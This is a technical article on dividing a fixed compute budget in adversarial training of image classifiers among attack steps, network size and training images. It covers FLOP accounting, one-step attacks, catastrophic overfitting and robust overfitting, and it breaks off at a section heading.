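# Allocating a fixed compute budget in adversarial training

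## Adversarial training and how its compute is counted

Adversarial training is a method of making an image classifier robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels them. For each training image, an algorithm searches for a small alteration that raises the classifier's error, and the training step then updates the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

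Because of the search, a common recipe needs about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training. Anyone who wants the most robustness from a fixed amount of computation has to decide how to divide it among a longer search for each image, more passes over the images, a larger network, and more training images, which now usually come from a generative model. Comparing these options requires a common unit, usually the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication.

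### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form. Let f be a classifier with parameters θ, the adjustable numbers (or weights) that training sets. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and L a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training picks θ to make the average loss small. Adversarial training instead solves

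$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation, the change made to the image, and the condition under "max" limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, the perturbation radius. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the network fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the network to reduce the loss under that perturbation. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed attack could do much damage.

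Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size, because the loss is a highly irregular function of δ. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random perturbation and repeats, for t = 1 to K,

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

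The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, the step size α sets how far each pixel moves, and the projection "proj" clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD-10 means K = 10. A single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points, the loss rose, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values each time. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can do.

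The perturbation radius ε and the number of attack steps K measure different things, although people call both the "strength" of an attack. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the radius as the maximum size of the perturbation. The radius therefore sets what the classifier has to withstand, while the number of steps sets how thoroughly the algorithm searches within that limit. Doubling ε makes the task harder without adding computation, whereas doubling K nearly doubles the computation for the search and leaves the task unchanged. A typical ten-step attack uses ε = 8/255 and a step size α of 2/255, so a pixel could move 20/255 in total, two and a half times the radius, which leaves room to reverse direction. A single step of that size would move it only a quarter of the radius (own arithmetic), so short attacks use larger steps.

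### TRADES

Many of the most robust classifiers train on a modified objective called TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error on attacked images into two parts. One part is the error the classifier makes on unaltered images anyway. The other comes from images that it labels correctly but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a small perturbation can carry them across. The loss has a term for each:

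$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the relative importance of the terms. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a small network, increasing β from 1 to 5 raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.01% to 81.72%.

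TRADES also changes the attack, which now searches for the perturbation that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the clean image, without using the label. The network therefore has to process the clean image as well as the attacked one, which adds compute.

### Robust accuracy and the two test beds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a named attack. The choice of attack matters because a weak one makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two features of plain PGD: its fixed step size, which stalls the search if poorly chosen, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is extremely confident. On one published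 CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero in nearly every pixel, so PGD had almost no information about how to change the image. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the attack work again.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
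- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image.

The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two of them, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. It is slow, so researchers often track progress during training with a faster 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher.

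Most of the evidence on how to spend compute comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The usual radius is 8/255, which means an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The larger test bed is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, usually processed at around 224 × 224 pixels, and its usual radius is 4/255. Robust accuracies on the two are not comparable because the images, classes and radius all differ.

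### From one image to a training budget

A training budget is a product of three numbers:

**FLOPs = (forward-pass equivalents per image) × (FLOPs per forward pass) × (samples seen)**

A forward pass runs an image through the network to get a prediction. The number of attack steps, K, determines how many passes each image needs, the size of the network determines the compute per pass, and the length of training determines how many images are processed. Training compute is the product of these three quantities. "Samples seen", written D, is the number of images processed over the whole run, including repeats.

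The first factor depends on how much compute a backward pass takes. At each layer, a full backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs, which is used to compute gradients in earlier layers, and with respect to the layer's weights, which is used to update the weights. Each of these gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass.

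An attack step is cheaper than a training step. It changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so it can skip the second job, and it costs two forward passes in all. From this Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, itemised the cost of one image under ten-step TRADES:

- the attack: ten steps at two passes each, 20;
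- the clean prediction that the attack tries to move away from: 1;
- forward passes on the clean and the attacked image to compute the TRADES loss: 2;
- a full backward pass through both images: 4.

The total is 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of ordinary training, and it matches the PyTorch FLOP counter's measurement of their training loop. Reusing the attack's clean prediction in the loss would save one of the 27 passes.

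For any K, the same items add up to 2K + 7. The table extends the count to shorter attacks. All values outside the K = 10 row are our own calculations, as is the entire column showing how many images the compute budget allows.

| Attack steps K | Forward passes per image (2K + 7) | Multiple of ordinary training | Images affordable for the price of one at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
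| 2 | 11 | 3.7 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 13 | 4.3 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 27 | 9.0 | 1.00 |

Seven of the passes do not depend on K, the number of attack steps, which limits how much compute a shorter attack can save. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one removes 90% of the attack's compute but only two thirds of the total. Going from three steps to two saves about 15% of the total.

### The 7822ND shortcut

Bartoldson and colleagues replaced the three-part product with a single formula for their networks:

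**FLOPs ≈ 7822 × N × D**

where N is the number of parameters. They checked it against more than 9,000 measurements from 233 combinations of model and dataset and never found an error above 1%. Researchers on language models use a similar rule with a much smaller constant, 6ND, and the gap between 6 and 7822 has two sources.

Ten-step TRADES accounts for a factor of nine because it takes 27 passes instead of 3. The rest of the difference comes from the forward pass. Dividing 7822 by 27 gives about 290 FLOPs per parameter per image, compared with 2 per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. A language model uses each weight roughly once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. The image classifiers here are convolutional, so each weight belongs to a small filter that slides across the image, and the network uses it again at every position. At two operations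 per use, 290 FLOPs means that the network uses the average weight at about 145 positions.

That number follows from the design of the WideResNet, the network family used in most of these experiments. (In a name like WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the depth in layers and 16 is a multiplier on the width.) On CIFAR-10 the layers fall into three stages, which work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, or 1,024, 256 and 64 positions. Each stage is twice as wide as the one before, so it has about four times as many weights. With weights in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, the average number of positions is (1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64) / 21, or 146, which gives 293 FLOPs per parameter (own arithmetic). Depth and width cancel out of this ratio, so the same constant can be used for the whole family.

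*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 10.5 billion FLOPs per forward pass and 36 million parameters for WideResNet-28-10, and 77.6 billion FLOPs and 266 million parameters for WideResNet-70-16. These independent measurements give 292 FLOPs per parameter for both networks (own arithmetic), within 1% of the figure implied by 7822.

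However, the constant assumes TRADES, ten steps, a WideResNet and 32-pixel images. For a different number of steps K on the same networks, the constant should be 290 × (2K + 7), which is about 2,610 at K = 1 and 3,190 at K = 2 (own arithmetic). For ImageNet or a different network design, the forward pass has to be measured again.

### Why budgets from different papers do not match

The forward passes match across the two papers, but the attack is counted differently. Debenedetti and colleagues used profiling software that could not measure backward passes, so they counted every backward pass, including those inside the attack, as two forward passes. An attack step therefore counts as three forward passes, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues count it as two. If the other items stay the same, one image under ten-step TRADES comes to the equivalent of 37 forward passes instead of 27, which raises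 the compute count for an identical run by 37% (own arithmetic).

The discrepancy also distorts comparisons between attacks. Going from ten steps to one divides the compute by 3.0 under the lower count and by 3.7 under the higher one. Estimates of the extra compute TRADES needs over the plain min-max loss differ too. Debenedetti and colleagues put it at 30% with one attack step and 8% with ten. The itemised count of Bartoldson and colleagues implies 80% and 17%, since the plain loss needs only 2K + 3 passes for K attack steps (own arithmetic).

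Two passes per step is the better estimate for an attack that skips the weight gradients. Code that computes those gradients and discards them uses three. In either case, FLOP totals can be safely compared within a paper, but comparing them across papers requires a recount.

Neither total includes all the computation involved. Debenedetti and colleagues leave out evaluating the model after each epoch and generating artificial training images, and they consider the image generation negligible next to training. The totals also don't measure memory or elapsed time. Debenedetti and colleagues report that 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES on a large WideResNet took more than 16 days on a machine with four Nvidia V100 processors.

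### Samples seen, unique images and epochs

An epoch used to mean one pass over the training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained on CIFAR-10 plus up to 50 million generated images, but defined an epoch as 50,000 images, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, however large the combined set was. This keeps training time comparable with older work, but the number of epochs no longer equals the number of times the network trains on each image.

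Their best run shows how much the three counts can differ. It lasted 2,000 epochs, so it processed 100 million samples. One fifth of each batch came from the 50,000 original images and the rest from the 50 million generated ones. The network therefore trained on each original image 400 times on average and on each generated image 1.6 times (own arithmetic). The run used about 50 million unique images, half the number of samples processed.

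A dataset's label can also overstate how much data a run used. Wang and colleagues also compared generated sets of different sizes in runs of 400 epochs. Each of these runs processes 20 million samples, so the one labelled "50M generated images" must have used fewer than half of them.

The compute budget counts every sample seen, including repeats. A repeated image takes as much compute to attack and learn from as a new one, though it may teach less. Bartoldson and colleagues mostly avoided this issue by showing each generated image about once in the runs behind their scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and data. In those runs, D stands for both samples seen and unique images. Their most robust model was trained with repeats, seeing 500 million samples drawn largely from 300 million unique generated images. It has 366 million parameters, and its training took about 1.4 × 10²¹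 FLOPs (own arithmetic from their formula).

### One budget spent three ways

The compute used in Wang and colleagues' best run is a convenient budget to divide. They trained a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters, on 100 million samples with ten-step TRADES and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 record in early 2023. The shortcut gives a total of 7822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The table applies the same budget to a smaller network and to a weaker attack (own arithmetic).

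| Use of the budget | Parameters N | Attack steps K | Samples seen D | Epochs of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run of Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 10 | 100 million | 2,000 |
| Smaller network, longer training | 79 million | 10 | 338 million | 6,760 |
| Weaker attack, longer training | 267 million | 2 | 245 million | 4,910 |

The 79-million-parameter network is a WideResNet-82-8, a size that Bartoldson and colleagues trained at this budget. The weaker attack could also allow a larger network instead of longer training. At K = 2 and 100 million samples, the network could have about 655 million parameters, well beyond the largest model in either scaling study. A planner who counted three passes per attack step would expect the switch to two steps to allow 285 million samples, 40 million more than counting fewer passes per step would give.

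Longer training also requires more generated images if each one is not to be repeated more often. With the same 50 million generated images and the same mixture, the smaller network would train on each generated image 5.4 times on average, and the network trained with the weaker attack would do so 3.9 times. Keeping the average at the original 1.6 would require about 169 million generated images for the smaller network and 123 million for the network trained with the weaker attack.

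## How many attack steps training needs

Cutting the attack from ten steps to two lets the same budget cover about two and a half times as many images, but the network trains on perturbations that are further from the worst case. The resulting loss of robustness depends on the perturbation radius, the dataset and how the short attack computes its step, and in some combinations the network loses all its robustness.

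### The argument for a strong attack

For one image with its label, write g(θ, δ) for the loss under a perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for the inner maximum, the worst-case loss that training should lower. Training needs the gradient of φ with respect to the weights θ. That looks awkward, because the worst perturbation itself moves whenever the weights change. To get round this, Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If g has a continuous gradient in θ, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

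$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

At the current weights, φ has the same gradient as g with δ* held fixed. An ordinary training step on the worst-case image is therefore a gradient descent step on the worst-case loss.

If the attack returns a perturbation other than the worst-case one, training lowers the loss there, but the worst-case loss may rise or fall. Suppose only two perturbations, a and b, are allowed, and the model has a single weight θ, with a loss of 2 + θ at a and 1 − 2θ at b (own example). At θ = 0, the worst case is a, with a loss of 2, and decreasing θ would lower it. If the attack finds b instead, training increases θ, which lowers the loss at b but raises the worst-case loss above 2.

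The theorem fits real networks only loosely. Their loss has kinks where the gradient jumps, which Mądry and colleagues reasonably set aside because training almost never lands exactly on one. A bigger problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues respond by shrinking the allowed set to a region where the local maximum is also the global one and applying the theorem there. This works, but the guarantee then covers only that region. If the region shrinks to a single point, the same reasoning justifies training on any perturbation, including a bad one.

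The theorem also requires a single worst perturbation, and near-ties seem to be common. The PGD runs that reached similar losses from different random starts ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. When several perturbations tie, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at another. The paper claims that the gradient at any maximiser still gives a descent direction, but its proof shows only that φ rises along the gradient. With ties, this does not imply that φ falls in the opposite direction.

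The better support is empirical, because the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout their training runs. So the argument gives a reason to want a good maximum, but it doesn't establish how good the maximum must be or how many steps it takes to find one.

### When an approximate maximum is enough

Training already tolerates noisy gradients, since each update uses only a small batch of images. A nearly worst perturbation might likewise give a nearly correct gradient. Testing this requires a measure of how close an attack has come to a maximum, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, supplied. They call it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). In the notation used here it is

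$$c(\delta) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_\delta L\|_1 - \langle \delta, \nabla_\delta L\rangle$$

where the first term is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixel values, and the second multiplies each pixel's displacement by its gradient and adds up the results. The difference is the extra loss the attack could still gain, judging by the current gradient, if it moved every pixel to the best end of its allowed range. With ε = 8, a pixel displaced by +5 whose gradient is 2 contributes 2 × (8 − 5) = 6, and at +8 it would contribute nothing (own arithmetic). The criterion reaches zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel sits at its limit on the side that raises the loss.

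Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by this value. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the value decreased. However, the measure scales with the gradient, so an attack stalled by a vanishing gradient, like those that Croce and Hein found in published defences, also scores near zero.

They then varied the training attack. With the step size fixed at ε/6, training with anywhere from 10 to 40 steps gave nearly the same robustness and nearly the same distribution of FOSC values. They explain that twelve steps of ε/6 add up to 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, so further steps add little. Step size mattered more: in 20-step training attacks, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks, with FOSC values clustered more tightly around zero than those from step sizes of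 ε or ε/8. The loss on the training examples was almost the same in all these settings, so the difference was not visible from the loss alone.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation radius, training with more than about ten attack steps (K) adds almost no robustness, provided the step size is reasonable. There is therefore little reason to use more of a fixed compute budget on a larger K.

### Measured returns below ten steps

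The most useful recent comparison comes from Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, who trained the same networks on the same data with one, two and ten attack steps at a radius of 8/255. They tested four kinds of one-step attack that matter here:

- FGSM takes its one step from the clean image.
- FGSM-RS first moves to a random point within the radius. Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced it in 2020 in *Fast Is Better than Free*.
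- N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds more noise and doesn't clip the result back to the radius.
- SORA, their own method, adapts the step size during training.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and PathMNIST is a set of small medical images. PreActResNet-18 is an 18-layer network. I calculated the pass counts using the 2K + 3 rule for the plain min-max loss.

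| Training attack | Passes per image | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| FGSM-RS | 5 | 42.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| N-FGSM | 5 | 43.95 | 45.26 | 21.75 | 1.90 |
| SORA | 5 | 43.83 | 44.96 | 21.56 | 35.54 |
| PGD-2 | 7 | 42.30 | 42.69 | 20.72 | 40.84 |
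| PGD-10 | 23 | 46.15 | 47.17 | 22.88 | 50.70 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, going from the best one-step method to ten steps adds 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points and multiplies the training compute by 4.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the same compute would add if it were used for extra images or a larger network. On PathMNIST the gain is 15 points, which would be hard to give up. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of PathMNIST to its fine textures, closely spaced classes and uneven class sizes. The value of K measured on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't carry over to other data, even at the same image scale and radius.

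PGD-2 does worse than N-FGSM on the CIFAR datasets despite its extra step, which is odd if K measures strength. This is probably because N-FGSM trains outside the radius used for testing. By default, its noise reaches 2ε and its step adds another ε, so without clipping a pixel can move by up to 3ε (own arithmetic). Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network fits this explanation, since PGD-2 kept 83.78% against 79.05% for N-FGSM, as expected if PGD-2 trained against milder perturbations. PGD-10 had about the same clean accuracy as N-FGSM, at 79.37%, but did better under attack, so the extra steps added robustness that the larger one-step perturbation didn't.

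These networks are all fairly small and were trained without generated images, so the differences may change in the much longer runs that produced the CIFAR-10 records.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Earlier work also found zeros like those in the table. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images and 95.1% of FGSM-attacked ones, but 0.0% of those attacked with 20-step PGD. Under the same PGD attack, the network got 3.5% right after ordinary training and 45.8% after training against seven-step PGD.

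Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to multi-step attacks collapses, usually within a single epoch, while accuracy against the one-step attack jumps. Clean accuracy can stay high, so measuring clean and one-step accuracy, the two checks that take the least compute, doesn't reveal the collapse.

FGSM always moves the full distance ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so training lowers the loss at that distance from each image but doesn't cover the points in between. The network can then learn a loss surface that rises just beyond the clean image and falls again before distance ε. The gradient at the clean image still points up the rise, but a full step jumps over it, so the attacked image may have a lower loss than the clean one. Training on such an image reinforces this shape. PGD takes smaller steps, so it stops on the rise and finds the errors there.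 In terms of Danskin's argument, FGSM keeps returning b while the worst case is a.

Accuracy at different distances shows the bend directly. Teymourian and colleagues attacked an FGSM-trained network with single steps of several sizes. Its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. The 3/255 step did far more damage than the 5/255 step, which would not be expected if the loss rose steadily with distance. For a network trained with PGD-10, accuracy fell as the step size grew, from 70.87% to 64.14% to 50.86%. They call the FGSM-trained network's pattern "epsilon overfitting" because the network has fitted particular sizes of perturbation.

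Random starts help because the attacked image no longer lands in the same place each time. Wong, Rice and Kolter found that a random start and a suitable learning-rate schedule were enough to make one-step training work on CIFAR-10, but the fix is fragile. In the later tests, FGSM-RS reached 42.48% on PreActResNet-18, but on a plain ResNet-18 it averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others collapsed. On WideResNet-28 it averaged zero. This failure matters because people who use one-step training to reduce compute will often want to use the difference to train a larger network. N-FGSM did work on WideResNet-28.

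### Step size, curvature and the perturbation radius

A short calculation shows when a single step goes too far. Let g now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, p for its sign, and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. For a step of size α in the direction p,

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{\top} H p$$

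The linear term raises the loss. If the surface bends downwards, the last term is negative and eventually wins. The loss peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^{\top} H p}$$

and a longer step overshoots the peak. The peak's position depends on the network and the image, not on the radius. A one-step attack of size ε is safe while ε stays below α*, so for a given loss surface a small radius is less likely to cause trouble. Put another way, the linear term grows with ε and the curved term with ε², so halving the radius halves the relative importance of curvature (own arithmetic). If curvature were negligible, the best allowed perturbation would be exactly ε times the gradient's sign, and FGSM would solve the inner maximisation in one step. Mądry and colleagues made the same point in words: at small radii the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples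 as PGD.

This is a tendency rather than a guarantee, because training changes the surface, and one-step training can itself create the curvature that defeats it.

SORA turns the calculation into a training rule. Computing H directly would be far too expensive, but the change in the gradient between the two ends of the step reveals the curvature along it. If g′ is the gradient at the attacked image, then g′ ≈ g + αHp, and substituting this into the formula for the peak gives

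$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^{\top} g' / \|g\|_1}$$

The attack already computes g, and the weight update yields g′ if its backward pass continues one layer further, to the image, so the estimate needs almost no extra compute. It is available too late for the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of the estimates for the next one. In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and cap the result at 2ε. They then draw the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*. Where the surface curves upwards, they use the cap.

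With these settings at 8/255, the step starts to shrink once the ratio in the denominator falls below about 0.68. The threshold is 0.36 at 4/255 and 0.84 at 16/255 (own arithmetic). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the step stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, but on PathMNIST it changed throughout training.

The table below gives accuracy under PGD-10 for CIFAR-10 networks trained at four radii. ATAS is another method that adapts the step size, and MultiGrad combines gradients from several points around the image. The MultiGrad figure at 8/255 comes from the paper's main results, because the paper's comparison by radius appears to repeat the AutoAttack figure at 8/255.

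| One-step method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.53 | 41.91 | 12.08 | 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 66.49 | 48.22 | 36.65 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 66.44 | 48.73 | 37.54 | 29.23 |
| SORA | 66.86 | 48.64 | 37.32 | 27.12 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, every method works, and the choice among the best three hardly matters. At 12/255 ATAS has mostly failed, and at 16/255 MultiGrad has collapsed too. SORA and N-FGSM perform about equally up to 12/255. At 16/255 N-FGSM is two points more robust, but SORA is more accurate on clean images (67.66% against 61.20%).

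On CIFAR-10, then, SORA is only slightly more robust than N-FGSM, and its advantage is on harder data. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 15.52% for N-FGSM and zero for plain FGSM. On PathMNIST the gap was more than 33 points. But N-FGSM did better with a WideResNet-28 on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, where it got 16.58% and SORA got 14.31%.

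Tuning also explains part of the gap on PathMNIST. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD-10 accuracy on that dataset from 18.84% to 37.08%, still below SORA's 43.56%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. Searching for the right setting quickly uses up the compute saved by training with one step, since five one-step trial runs take more compute than one ten-step run (own arithmetic). Teymourian and colleagues kept SORA's settings fixed across all datasets, which is probably its most valuable property for someone with a fixed budget.

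The ablation on PathMNIST supports only part of the paper's explanation. Removing the adaptive step size cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw for each pixel cut it only to 45.35%, although the paper's account of catastrophic overfitting gives variety in the perturbations a large role. The random start remained, though, and may have supplied enough variety.

### Fewer steps early in training

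K can change during a run. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run and found much lower values at epoch 10, which meant the attack converged easily early on and the network was training on very strong examples before it had learned much. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, and the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Late in training, PGD also converged better than in the all-PGD run, with above 35% of examples scoring below 0.1 instead of under 30%.

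With the plain loss and ten steps, this switch saves 13% of the training compute (own arithmetic) and also improves robustness.

Another reason to start with a weak attack is that a strong one can prevent a network from learning, not just slow it down. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to predict one fixed class, although ordinary training of the same networks succeeded. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PathMNIST with ten-step TRADES, it ended at 18.64% on every measure, both clean and attacked, which is the score for always guessing the most common class.

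Wang, Ma and colleagues turned their finding into a gradual schedule. At epoch t, the attack on an image stops once its FOSC value falls to

$$c_t = \max\!\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

The threshold starts at c_max, the average value for a batch of weak examples such as FGSM ones. It falls linearly to zero at epoch T′, slightly before training ends, so the last epochs use the full attack. The paper reports a significant gain in robustness over ordinary PGD training.

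The rule also varies the number of steps between images, since some attacks converge sooner than others. In the algorithm, though, an image that has met the threshold stops changing but stays in the batch, and the loop runs until every image has met the threshold or it reaches K steps. One slow image can therefore keep the whole batch running. To save compute, the code has to remove finished images from the batch.

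Amata, which Ye and colleagues proposed in 2020, follows a preset schedule that begins with a few large steps and gradually moves to more, smaller ones. They reported similar or better robustness in about a third to a half of the usual training time. For comparison, a linear increase from one step to ten averages 5.5 steps and saves 39% of the compute under the plain loss (own arithmetic). Saving more requires keeping the number of steps low for longer or comparing against a baseline that uses more than ten.

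Training can also use one attack step by default and switch to PGD only when something goes wrong. Li and colleagues tried this in 2020, using a drop in PGD accuracy as the signal, but the repeated PGD tests were the slowest part of their method. Teymourian and colleagues suggest replacing those tests with the cosine similarity between the two gradients that SORA already uses, which takes almost no extra compute to monitor. In the run they traced, this similarity began to drop at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before one-step and PGD accuracy visibly separated, which is early enough to change the attack before the collapse.

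### Different numbers of steps for different images

A longer attack is also more useful for some images than for others. Friendly Adversarial Training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, stops the attack on an image a small, fixed number of steps after the network first misclassifies it. An image close to the boundary between two classes crosses it almost at once and gets few steps, while one that the network classifies securely gets all K. As the network becomes more robust, more images get all K steps, so the method saves less compute.

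BulletTrain (Hua et al., 2021) does nearly the opposite. It predicts which images lie near the boundary and gives them most of the attack compute. It gives less to images that the network already classifies robustly and to images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Hua and colleagues reported a 2.2-fold speed-up for TRADES on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean or robust accuracy. If that figure applies to the whole training step, it corresponds to an average of about 2.6 attack steps per image instead of ten (own arithmetic).

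The two rules conflict because they address different problems. Friendly Adversarial Training is designed to avoid examples so far across the decision boundary that they disrupt learning, and it saves compute as a by-product. BulletTrain is based on the assumption that strong examples are useful, and is designed to avoid computing them for images whose outcome they won't change. BulletTrain's aim is more relevant to a fixed budget, and its reported saving is much larger than the 13% from using FGSM in the early epochs. However, its evidence comes from training on the original CIFAR-10 images. If a run shows each generated image only once or twice, there is little history for predicting where an image lies relative to the boundary.

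### Making each step cheaper

Recent work also reduces the compute each attack step needs, which would weaken the case for cutting K. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) observe that the values inside a network change less and less from one attack step to the next. Their attack recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a set threshold and otherwise reuses the previous output. They report adversarial training of comparable quality at 30% of the original budget. Ten of these steps would use about as much compute as two ordinary ones if the 30% covers the whole training step, or three if it covers only the attack (own arithmetic). The saving in elapsed time may be smaller, since skipping scattered parts of a computation doesn't always speed up a GPU.

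Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace the attack with a penalty on the network's response along the directions in which it is most sensitive. They compute these directions during the forward pass. The penalty takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method matched 40-step training when the perturbation was at most 1.2% of the image's overall magnitude, and three-step training up to 2%. Since it matched both at the smaller size, three-step training is the fairer comparison, and the method saves only about 7% of that attack's compute (own arithmetic). Beyond 2% it fell behind, because the calculation treats the network as linear around each image, which is the same condition that makes a single gradient step safe.

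## When more epochs on the same images stop helping

The simplest way to use compute saved on the attack is to train for more epochs. On a fixed set of images, this helps only up to a point, after which the network keeps getting more robust on its training images but its robust accuracy on new images falls.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this drop robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Ordinary overfitting is a gap between performance on training images and on new ones. In standard training, the gap usually does little harm because test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits its training set perfectly, so people train for as long as their compute budget allows. In adversarial training, test error starts to rise as training continues.

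Catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that one-step training can cause, differs from robust overfitting. A multi-step attack reveals the collapse even on the training images, while robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, and only on held-out images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the collapse to the restricted directions in which FGSM perturbs images. Preventing it doesn't prevent the slower decline from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 by reducing FGSM's step to 7/255, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% as training continued.

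### Best and final checkpoints

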